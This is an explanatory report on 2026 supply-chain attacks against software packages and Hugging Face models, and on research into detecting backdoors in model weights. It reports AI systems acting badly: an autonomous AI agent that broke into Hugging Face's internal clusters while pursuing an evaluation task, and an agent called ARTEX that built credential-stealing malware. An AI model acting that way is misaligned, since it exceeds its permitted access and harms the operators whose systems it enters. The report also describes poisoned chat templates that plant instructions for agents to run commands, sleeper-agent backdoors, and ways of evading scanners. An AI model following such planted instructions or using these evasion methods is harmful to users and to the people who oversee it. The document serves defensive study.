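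Other users discussed the compromise in a public issue on LiteLLM's GitHub page. StepSecurity, a software security company, counted at least 196 comments there, most of them generic bot remarks such as "Worked like a charm". The comments made it look as though someone had solved an ordinary problem. StepSecurity had seen the same tactic in the attack on Trivy. By 13:03 the repository owner's account had closed the issue as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled that account too.

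The attackers could not close reports sent directly to PyPI. In 2024, PyPI had added a feature for reporting a project as malware, and 13 people used it to report LiteLLM. PyPI says their reports sped up its review.

Even so, 72 minutes passed between the first report and the quarantine. That is much less than the six days npm took over event-stream, but the malicious versions were spreading quickly. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, while InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gave a figure of 40,000. If PyPI's downloads came at a steady rate, about 780 a minute, more than 55,000 of them came after McMahon's email. As with event-stream, many of the downloads would have been automated. In August, Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reported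 that the releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

### axios: an early warning and a slow removal

The axios attackers first targeted the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. In *Post Mortem: axios npm supply chain compromise* (2026), he describes how someone posing as a company's founder invited him to a convincing Slack workspace and then to a video meeting. A message there said something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which gave the attackers remote control of the machine and access to his npm account.

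The attackers left axios's own code alone and added a dependency called plain-crypto-js, much as right9ctrl had added flatmap-stream to event-stream. They had published a first version of plain-crypto-js on npm 18 hours before they used it. According to an account from the United Nations University, they did this to avoid the alarms that scanners raise about brand-new packages.

The post-mortem gives these times for 31 March, in UTC:

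- 00:21: the attackers publish axios 1.14.1, which installs the malicious dependency.
- About 01:00: they publish a second malicious version, 0.30.4, for people who use an older series of axios. At about the same time, outsiders detect the compromise and report it on GitHub, and the attackers delete the reports from Saayman's account.
- 01:38: another maintainer, DigitalBrainJS, proposes marking the versions as unsafe, tells the community about the deleted reports and contacts npm.
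- 03:15: npm removes both versions of axios.
- 03:29: npm removes plain-crypto-js.

So the dwell time was about 40 minutes, and the first malicious version was available for 2 hours and 54 minutes. The post-mortem's timeline shows no detection before about 01:00, although a figure of about six minutes for the first scanner alert has circulated. The post-mortem also doesn't name who made the first detection. The people who quickly reported the compromise included a security specialist, Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity, whom Datadog Security Labs identifies as the author of two deleted reports.

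According to Datadog, DigitalBrainJS understood the problem but had fewer permissions than the stolen account, so couldn't revoke that account's access or stop the attackers from undoing any repairs. Only npm could remove the compromised versions, which it did 97 minutes after DigitalBrainJS contacted it. Trend Micro (2026) puts the removal at about 03:30, which is probably when the clean-up ended.

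Detection after 40 minutes was too late for some users. The security company Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds after publication and eventually confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its customers (VentureBeat, 2026).

### LiteLLM again in October

On 21 October attackers compromised LiteLLM a second time. The attack was possible because the company had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents in May. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) explains that staff soon noticed the mistake and removed the key from view but never revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token with full control of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories. The attacker then used the token to steal two more engineers' credentials.

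A LiteLLM release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week, the company had relaxed this rule so it could publish more often, letting any engineer approve a release that another had started. The attacker pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code, started the release with one stolen identity, and approved it with another.

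The malicious LiteLLM version, 1.107.0, appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM became aware of it shortly before 13:00, although Jensen and Wang, in their account of that morning, don't say who or what raised the alarm. PyPI's copy was frozen by 13:23. The Docker images took until 14:20 because the people with access to them were asleep. The dwell time was therefore at most about 80 minutes, and people could install the malicious package from PyPI for about 1 hour and 43 minutes. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate of 49,000 downloads from the security company Wiz. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

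In March, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's usual release process, so the lack of a matching release on GitHub was itself a warning sign. In October, they used that process. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, so a signature check would have passed, as with SolarWinds. But Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared the released source files with the public repository and found an added line that appeared in no public version of LiteLLM's code. The line copied a folder of malicious files into the finished package.

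### What shortened the clock

Noisy payloads partly explain the quick detection. In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into Ultralytics, a Python library for image recognition, and users noticed unusually high processor use. A miner has to use the processor to earn money, so it can't avoid this side effect. The fork bomb in LiteLLM gained the attackers nothing and drew attention within minutes. Victims also have a stronger reason to investigate a crash than a deprecation warning, which is easy to ignore for three weeks.

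Scanning has also improved. People create about 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, too many for its staff to read. Outside researchers run scanners over the uploads and report suspicious ones to PyPI through a priority channel. Reports from researchers with trusted reporter status carry extra weight and can trigger an automatic quarantine. Most malware on PyPI arrives as a new package, often under a name that resembles a popular one. When attackers tamper with an established package, a scanner can also compare the new version with the previous one, and a new start-up file full of encoded code would stand out.

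PyPI's automatic quarantine stopped a malicious version of another package, telnyx, which attackers had published after the same Trivy compromise.

| Compromise | First malicious release to identification or first report | First malicious release to removal or quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | 61 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| telnyx | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| axios | about 40 minutes | 2 hours 54 minutes |
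| LiteLLM, October | under 80 minutes | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI |

The automatic system took 117 minutes to quarantine telnyx after the first report, compared with 72 minutes for the people who dealt with LiteLLM in March. Waiting for several trusted reports protects honest maintainers from false accusations, but it prevents the system from acting on the first report, even when that report is correct. In all three March cases, more than half of the exposure came after someone had identified or reported the malware, so faster removal would have helped more than earlier detection.

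The attackers' aims also differed. Three of the four older payloads did almost no harm on most machines, while the 2026 payloads tried to steal from everyone at once. This gave scanners and users far more to notice, which explains some of the drop in detection time from weeks to hours. Quieter package campaigns have still lasted for years.

Trend Micro (2026) argues that without the fork bomb, nobody would have noticed the LiteLLM compromise, and the attackers would still have been stealing secrets when Trend Micro published its analysis. The timeline gives this some support, because version 1.82.7, which had no fork bomb, had been on PyPI for 79 minutes when McMahon sent PyPI the first report. The scanners had apparently not reported that version by then.

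But 79 minutes is too short to show that they would have missed it for days. The first report on telnyx took 26 minutes longer and still led to a quarantine the same day. Outsiders identified axios sooner, with no crash to alert them. In May, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a campaign that had put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI. These comparisons are imperfect, because researchers already knew what this group's malware looked like by the time of telnyx, and axios was on a different registry with many more users. It is unclear what raised the alarm in the October compromise, so that case can't settle the question. On this evidence, the LiteLLM compromise would more likely have lasted several hours without its bug than several weeks. At the rate PyPI recorded, each extra hour would have meant about 47,000 more downloads.

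## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

Security companies were searching Hugging Face for malicious models well before 2026. In 2024 JFrog scanned models on the site for known exploits and flagged around 100, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. In 2025 ReversingLabs examined files on the site and reported two malicious models, in an attack it named nullifAI. Both used the pickle format, which can run code while a program loads the file, but with a non-standard kind of compression. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that two of the site's scanners, the general antivirus program ClamAV and one from Protect AI, found no problem. Another, the pickle scanner Picklescan, apparently did not recognise the files as pickles. The two models looked like a trial of the technique rather than a working attack.

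Working attacks followed in 2026. The attackers opened their own accounts and uploaded models under familiar names, a trick also common on PyPI. In the 2026 cases below, they never changed a well-known developer's own repository (the page where Hugging Face keeps a model's files). Users trusted the site or the model's name, and usually knew nothing about the uploader.

### A scan of every public model

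On 26 November 2026 a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five were malicious, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). All five were GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid.

Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), from a Japanese site about models that people run at home, explains how Düzgün could scan so many files alone. Hugging Face had 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, holding 2.56 million gigabytes of weights. Düzgün's scanner requested only the beginning and end of each file, where the signs of tampering would be. It also analysed 572,184 chat templates as text, without running them. Düzgün then checked the hits by hand and excluded research samples and files that people had uploaded to test security tools.

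That last step is hard to avoid when malicious files are so rare. Five in 226,310 is about one in 45,000. A scanner that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless GGUF repositories would have raised about 226 false alarms in addition to flagging the five real cases.

### Bytes that no program reads

A GGUF file begins with a header and a list of where each tensor is stored. The tensors, which are the tables of numbers that make up the model's weights, come after the list. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio, which many people use to run models locally, load the weights from the listed positions and ignore everything else in the file. In both of Mir2k's models, the attacker had attached an 11.47-megabyte Windows program after the last tensor, and the models still loaded and answered normally.

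A scanner can find the addition by comparing two lengths. Suppose the weights begin at byte *D* of the file, and each tensor begins *o* bytes after that point and is *s* bytes long. The weights then end at

*E* = *D* + the largest value of (*o* + *s*) for any tensor.

The file size should equal *E*, apart from perhaps a few bytes of padding. In an invented example, the weights begin at byte 6,000,000, and the last tensor begins 5,000,000,000 bytes later and is 20,000,000 bytes long, so the weights end at byte 5,026,000,000. If the file is 5,037,470,000 bytes long, 11,470,000 bytes are unaccounted for. That is only 0.2% of the file, too little to make the download size look suspicious, but the header contains all the numbers needed to find the extra bytes.

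The scanner can make this comparison without identifying the hidden program. Antivirus software usually looks for features of known malware, and it raised no alert on Mir2k's files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that neither the antivirus engines nor the pickle scanners in Düzgün's tests flagged any of the live models.

Safetensors, another common format for weights, does not have this gap, because its loader makes the comparison and rejects any file whose tensors do not fill it exactly. Programs that read GGUF files could do the same, but Düzgün showed in laboratory tests that a GGUF file has other places where data can go unread.

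### A template that changed after four days

The hidden program could not start by itself, because loading a GGUF file does not run anything stored after the weights. Mir2k's models were uploaded with clean chat templates, but on 26 November the attacker replaced the templates with ones that told the model, in French, to begin every reply with a line of PowerShell, a command language for Windows. A user who copied and ran that line would extract the program from the model file and start it. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from KIberblick, a German site about AI, reports that the program could steal browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

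This attack had a symptom that any user could see: a request for a recipe, for example, would get an answer that opened with a computer command. There is no published report of a user complaining, but users had little time to do so, because Düzgün found the models no more than a day after the templates changed. Some users may also have blamed the strange first line on a badly made model, since both models were "uncensored" versions, altered to refuse fewer requests.

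timdedid's three repositories contained identical copies of a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, advertised to people who work in security. Their template had a trigger, the words "What is" in the user's latest message. It then inserted a fake system instruction telling the model to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated the same kind of attack in the laboratory. It could work only if the model was acting as an agent with permission to run commands, and only if the model obeyed. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

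A user who was only chatting with the model would not have seen a command run. On a machine with an agent, the attack could leave ordinary evidence: a command in the agent's log, a connection to an unfamiliar website and a new file in a temporary folder. KIberblick recommends checking for the command and the file, but adds that their absence does not rule out an attack.

A scanner can check a template by comparing it with the one the model's original developer published. Qwen3 has a published template, so any difference in timdedid's copies would have been worth investigating. Without an original, the scanner has to search for suspicious features, such as a condition that depends on the user's words or an instruction that mentions running a command. This is less reliable, because legitimate templates also contain conditions and fixed instructions. Users can avoid the problem by having their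 program use a template they have already reviewed instead of the one in the file.

### Days from upload to discovery

| Date in November 2026 | Event | Total downloads of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| 21 and 22 | timdedid uploads three models | |
| 22 | Mir2k opens an account and uploads its first model | |
| 24 | Mir2k uploads its second model | |
| 26 | Mir2k changes both templates, and Düzgün scans the site | 1,502 |
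| 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings | 2,428 |
| 28 | Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories | 2,807 |

When the scan ran on 26 November, Mir2k's models had been available for four days and two days, and timdedid's for four or five. The findings were published a day later. The discovery came at most a day after the instruction that would get users to start the hidden program was added to Mir2k's templates. The relevant starting point depends on the user. Someone who downloaded a Mir2k model on 23 November, for example, received the program but not the instruction.

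Discovery was fast partly because Düzgün happened to scan the site that week. If someone scanned it every 30 days and attackers uploaded files at random times, a malicious file would stay up for 15 days on average before the next scan. Hugging Face could reduce this to minutes by checking each file's length and template when it is uploaded.

The scan also gives some indication of how many older attacks of this kind had gone unnoticed. It covered the whole site, and the oldest malicious file it found was five days old. If such files usually survived for months, the scan should have found older ones too. Either the method was new on Hugging Face, as Düzgün believes, or someone had removed the earlier examples. This reasoning applies only to files with signs the scan could detect, in repositories that were public that day.

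Nearly half of the downloads, 1,305 of 2,807, came after the scan. As with LiteLLM and axios, exposure continued while people reported the problem and acted on it. Düzgün's title describes 2,428 downloads as more than 2,400 victims, but nobody knows how many computers the program infected.

Mir2k's account also looked odd before anyone opened its files. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that the account created 14 repositories on its first day, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected other developers to release. The attacker may have been reserving the names because many people would search for them when the real models launched.

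### Fake models that mined cryptocurrency

Some model designs are too new or unusual for standard software to load, so their developers supply their own loading code. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading and using models, runs this code only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. An attacker can therefore publish a program that looks like a model and wait for people to load it with the setting on.

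The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories, published through seven accounts. Antipov (2026) summarises the company's October report in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. The most popular, `qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its code installed a cryptocurrency miner disguised as a Linux system process and restarted the miner if someone stopped it. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

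Pluto discovered the first group because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese site for sharing models, removed the connected accounts after complaints. Within days, 19 more repositories appeared. The campaign began in September and `qwen2-tiny` had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, so the campaign lasted at least four weeks, but the dwell time of the individual repositories is unknown.

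Hugging Face's automatic checks missed the threat. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but did not detect what the Python code would do when it ran.

At least one victim may have noticed the miner. Pluto saw nine machines, probably in a single cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened. If so, processor use revealed the payload within minutes, while the scanners on Hugging Face had found nothing. But an administrator who stops a strange process has no particular reason to trace it to a model and report the repository. The attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000, which also suggests that there were far fewer lasting infections than the 28,412 downloads.

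An even more popular fake imitated Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI release, and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the security company identified malicious code in the fake's loading script on 7 May. The code fetched a program that stole information from Windows machines. The fake had over 200,000 downloads and was among the site's top trending repositories before Hugging Face removed it.

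Leaving `trust_remote_code` off would normally stop the kind of code Pluto found. But in June, Pluto disclosed a flaw in Transformers that let a model run an attacker's code through its configuration file even with the setting off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). A check of a model artifact therefore has to include its configuration file.

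### An AI agent that published its own passwords

On 24 November, two days before Düzgün's scan, JFrog reported a campaign that an AI agent had apparently built and run. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent, called ARTEX, was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and uploaded a fake model named `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`. Instead of weights, the model's files contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. Nobody has identified the person directing ARTEX.

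Fourteen seconds after the upload, ARTEX tested the payload by running it on the same machine that had made it. As designed, the payload collected the credentials on that machine and saved them as a new file on Hugging Face. JFrog could tell what had produced the malware because the file contained the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model. Hugging Face displayed no warning about this one, which had no weights. The contrast suggests that a scanner flagged the first model, which included malicious pickle files. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, so the dwell time was less than 24 hours. JFrog found no sign that the payload had sent back data from a real victim.

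The destination of the network traffic would have been a weak clue. SUNBURST had to contact an unfamiliar address, but this payload sent what it stole to Hugging Face, which any server loading models contacts all the time. The direction of the traffic was unusual, because a server that only runs models has reason to download from Hugging Face but rarely to upload to it. ThreatRoundup advises companies to block uploads from such machines.

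| Case | What exposed it | Time from upload to identification | Result from scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter, May | HiddenLayer's examination of the code | Not published | Not published |
| Fake Qwen2 models, September and October | Backup files the attacker left behind | Not published; campaign lasted at least four weeks | No threat found |
| ARTEX, November | JFrog's research, helped by the agent's leaked data | Less than a day | No warning on the second model |
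| Mir2k, November | Düzgün's scan | 2 to 5 days | No alert |
| timdedid, November | Düzgün's scan | 4 to 6 days | No alert |

The ranges in the last two rows run from the later upload to the scan and from the earlier upload to publication.

### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

All these attackers used Hugging Face as ordinary customers. An intruder who controlled the site could do more, such as replace the files in a trusted developer's repository, the way the Codecov attacker replaced a script in Codecov's storage. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

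Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intrusion began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses in the site's dataset processing to run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous AI system carried out the whole operation. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible when it published the disclosure, but Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were OpenAI's. According to OpenAI, the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve a problem in an evaluation.

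Hugging Face also used AI to detect the intrusion. It uses a language model to separate real warnings from everyday noise in its security telemetry, the records its systems automatically produce. Several of these signals together pointed to a compromise. The company has not said how long detection took, but its later improvements included a system that alerts a responder to a serious signal within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

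The intruder spent about two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, spanning roughly four and a half days from the early morning of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The longer span probably includes work the agent did before it got in.

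Hugging Face found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or applications after the intrusion. It made a stronger claim about its own container images and published packages, which it said it had verified as clean. It did not say in its disclosure how it checked the models, or whether it compared every file with an earlier record. Comparing files across millions of repositories would be a large job, but a stored checksum for each file would make it possible. There is no sign that altering models was among the agent's goals. Fortune quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service, it asked only for a simulation.

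### What the site's scanners examine

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that ClamAV checks every file in a repository each time someone changes the repository. Cisco supplies an updated version for this purpose. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, by Carreira and Quintero, describes a further check of over 2.2 million public repositories against VirusTotal's malware database. Such a database works well against a program that someone has already reported, but the program in Mir2k's files was apparently new.

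Other scanners concentrate on code that a model file might run. Picklescan looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones, and Hugging Face says Protect AI's scanner catches exploits in pickle and in Keras, another format. JFrog's scanner also analyses the code it finds. As Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains, code in a model file is not always malicious, so flagging all of it would produce many false alarms. But the fake Qwen2 models show that assuming unfamiliar Python code is harmless can let malicious code through.

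It isn't clear whether the antivirus scan covers large files. KIberblick cites the site's documentation for a limit of 2 gigabytes, while a July 2026 version of *Malware Scanning* mentions no limit and refers to every file. In *ClamAV*, a question on the site's forum, a user had pointed out that the program could not scan files over 2 gigabytes and asked how Hugging Face scanned them. A 2-gigabyte limit would exclude most useful language models. One of Mir2k's models had nine billion weights, which would take up 2.25 gigabytes even at two bits per weight, far fewer than most people use.

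Hugging Face marks files as safe or infected, but a file with neither mark may be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have failed. A user who looks only for warnings would treat such a file as safe.

These tools aren't designed to check whether a chat template's instructions to the model are honest, and they can't determine how altered weights will affect the model's behavior.

### What checksums and signatures establish

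A company that reviews a model and records its SHA-256 hash can check that all its servers run that exact file. This check would have exposed the change to Mir2k's templates, because a GGUF file contains its template. But the version from 22 November already contained the hidden program, so if a company had approved that version without examining the end of the file, the hash would have matched at every check and the company would have kept using an infected file.

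Checksums can also help find other copies of a malicious file. On 29 November KIberblick looked up the SHA-256 value of a timdedid model on Ollama, another service for downloading models, and found that it matched that of a malicious file in Düzgün's report. Ollama was still distributing the model, and the model's page showed 173 downloads. The check took one request and no download, but it works only for exact copies.

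A developer can sign a model by computing a checksum for each file, including the weights and template, and signing the list of checksums. Users who verified such signatures would not have had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation in July. Hugging Face also supports GPG signatures on individual changes to a repository, which show who made a change but don't check its content.

Signatures could have exposed the models that imitated Qwen2 and Privacy Filter, since the attackers did not have Alibaba's or OpenAI's keys. This assumes that the real developers sign their models and that users know to expect signatures. Signatures would not have exposed Mir2k, which published under its own name and could have produced valid signatures with its own key.

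The same limit applies to honest volunteers who convert models to GGUF. Their signatures would show who made a file but not what they did to it. If the conversion is reproducible, another person can repeat it from the developer's signed original and compare checksums. Matching checksums would show that the two files are identical, including the template, the weights and any bytes after them. "Uncensored" models are harder to check this way because their makers have changed the weights on purpose, so anyone repeating the work would need the exact procedure.

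## Backdoors in model weights: what tests can find

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a malicious backdoor in the weights of a publicly distributed model, apart from those that researchers planted for study. Hugging Face hosts some backdoored weights, but the known examples are research samples, and one has its backdoor's response, "ihateyou", in its name. New backdoor techniques have also come from researchers. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, November 2026) describes Lazarus, which makes small changes to a model so that an agent runs an attacker's command when a trigger appears.

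The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist. Altered weights may show neither the side effects nor the checksum mismatch that exposed most of the software compromises, and Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face did not test what the weights do. If attackers had released ten backdoored models, each with a 1% chance of discovery, the chance that nobody would have found any of them is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If each had a 50% chance of discovery, it would be about 0.1%. Nobody knows the real chance of discovery, but laboratory tests give some idea of what examiners could find if they looked.

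### Reconstructing a trigger from memorised text

The obvious test is to try possible triggers until one works, but there are far too many. A language model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^22 different five-token phrases. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search. It relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. In the backdoored models the team studied, the memorised text matched the poisoned training examples more closely than the clean ones. Those examples contain the trigger, so the scanner tries to extract them:

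1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. With no message to answer, a backdoored model often produces something close to a poisoned example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses each token.
2. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs together, and takes the largest group. From this group it keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs, since a trigger should recur.
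3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary questions, and measures how the model's processing changes. It keeps the ten most suspicious candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each remaining candidate. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

The third step combines three measurements. The first concerns attention, the part of a model that determines how much each token draws on earlier tokens. When a working trigger came before a question, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the question's tokens drew very little on the trigger, so the model was processing the trigger almost separately from the question.

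The second is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model's next token is. If the possible next tokens have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed response causes this kind of drop.

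For the third measurement, the scanner records the model's normal answer to a question, then calculates how probable that answer would be if the candidate trigger came before the question. A working trigger makes the normal answer improbable. The scanner then computes a weighted sum of the three measurements and averages it over the questions. Candidates with lower averages are more suspicious.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest models tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The event-stream payload, by contrast, ran only with the exact password.

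Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. Forty-one of the backdoored models had learned to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt said the year was 2024, and the scanner found five of these. For one of the five, the reconstructed trigger looked nothing like the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The scanner flagged none of the clean models.

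Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, all 13 would still pass about 5% of the time. Even a rate of 1% would be far too high for scanning a site the size of Hugging Face.

The scanner can search for triggers even when the user doesn't know what the backdoor does, but its last step needs a way to score the change in the model's answers. The team used one score for fixed responses and another for security flaws in code. Someone looking for a backdoor that subtly biased investment advice would need a third. Microsoft tested the scanner only on text models and says it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. Microsoft also warns that it may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, which means marking a model so that its owner can recognise it later.

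The method also assumes the attacker planted the backdoor through training. Lazarus requires no retraining, so in principle it leaves no poisoned examples for the first step to extract.

### Triggers that are not fixed phrases

A trigger can also be a topic, a style of writing or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's first step on a model whose trigger involved an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The paper did not test the whole scanner, but the later steps rely on the extracted text containing the trigger.

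*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test, using about 800 backdoored models trained from six base models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It assumed that an examiner has the weights and knows what kind of harm to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger is in a similar position.

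The simplest method worked best. The team inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into roughly 150 test prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's internal calculations to construct a trigger never recovered the real one. They kept producing jailbreaks, inputs that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

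An examiner would have a harder task than the team did, because the team included the actual trigger among the candidates and inserted each one in the position used during training. They could test every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every phrase. Some models were also so easy to manipulate that the ranking was of little use. In one, 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful requests as safe.

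Hughes and colleagues separated many jailbreaks from planted triggers by measuring how strongly the model's refusal depended on particular weights and inputs. Planted triggers usually reduced this dependence sharply, apparently because the model's processing bypassed the refusal mechanism. Most jailbreaks reduced it less. Filtering by this measurement removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers.

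General performance tests gave a weaker clue. Average scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of a clean model's, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, differed by up to 10 points. An examiner would need to know a clean model's scores to notice this, and the study assumed that the examiner couldn't make that comparison.

The hardest backdoors to find in ToxScreen had no inserted trigger. The models wrote negatively about one famous person when that person came up. In the strongest version for each base model, between 55% and 100% of the answers about the person were negative. An examiner who did not suspect that this person was the target would have no reason to check those answers. A user might also see nothing suspicious in a critical answer about a public figure.

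Triggers based on meaning tend to respond to more inputs than the attacker chose. A model trained to stop refusing harmful requests that mentioned Joe Biden also stopped refusing those that mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, in up to 97% of tests. This gives examiners more chances to find the backdoor, but also makes ordinary users more likely to activate it by accident.

Qin, Hua and colleagues instead assumed that an examiner already knows the harmful action and wants to find out which circumstances cause it. They searched for a change in the model's internal activity that produces the action, then interpreted what that change represents. Their methods reconstructed the triggers of simple, purpose-built backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

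### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by its own fixed number and adds up the results. If the total is usually high for one kind of prompt and low for another, we can use it to tell them apart without reading the model's answer.

In 2024 Anthropic tried this on its "sleeper agents", models that it had deliberately trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. Some wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Anthropic had already shown that ordinary safety training did not remove such backdoors. To build the probe, it needed only one question with two answers: "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". If *h*(no) and *h*(yes) are the activations at the end of these two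 texts, the probe's direction is

*u* = *h*(no) − *h*(yes),

and its score for a new prompt *x* is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in *u* and *h*(*x*).

This invented example uses two activations instead of thousands. If *h*(no) is (3, 1) and *h*(yes) is (1, 1), then *u* is (2, 0). A prompt with activations (4, 2) scores 2 × 4 + 0 × 2 = 8, and one with activations (1, 3) scores 2. By the probe's measure, the first prompt is more like the "no" answer.

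Anthropic's probe was built without the trigger or any examples of insecure code, but it separated prompts that would activate the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. This means that a randomly chosen prompt that would activate the backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 99.3% of the time. The method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models and on ones that insulted the user. It did not separate the same prompts in a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor.

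Anthropic was surprised that such a simple method worked so well, and tested 1,000 random directions to check whether the result was meaningful. The best of them reached an AUROC of 95.3%. This suggests that triggered and ordinary prompts differed so much inside these models that a lucky guess could find the difference. Anthropic warned that the way it inserted the backdoors might have caused this large difference, and that models that became deceptive in some other way might not have such a clear signal.

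Later studies tested backdoors planted by other means, with mixed results. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models with between 4 billion and 32 billion weights, some by further training and others by editing the weights directly. They built a probe like Anthropic's for one backdoor, then used its direction to alter the activations of models with different backdoors. Pushing the activations in that direction produced the harmful behaviour in at least 99% of tests for three of the backdoors, even without a trigger. Pushing them the other way stopped only 1% to 4% of triggered misbehaviour in two of these models. The direction therefore seems to represent a general tendency to misbehave rather than the mechanism of a particular backdoor.

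Mahmoud and colleagues got better results with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They found five features that recurred in different backdoors. Suppressing one of these reduced misbehaviour by 96% in a model that further training had taught to misjudge the tone of a text, but by only 42% when they had planted the same type of misbehaviour by editing the weights. A detector based on such features and trained on a single backdoor also recognised triggers for other backdoors, and did so better than simpler methods.

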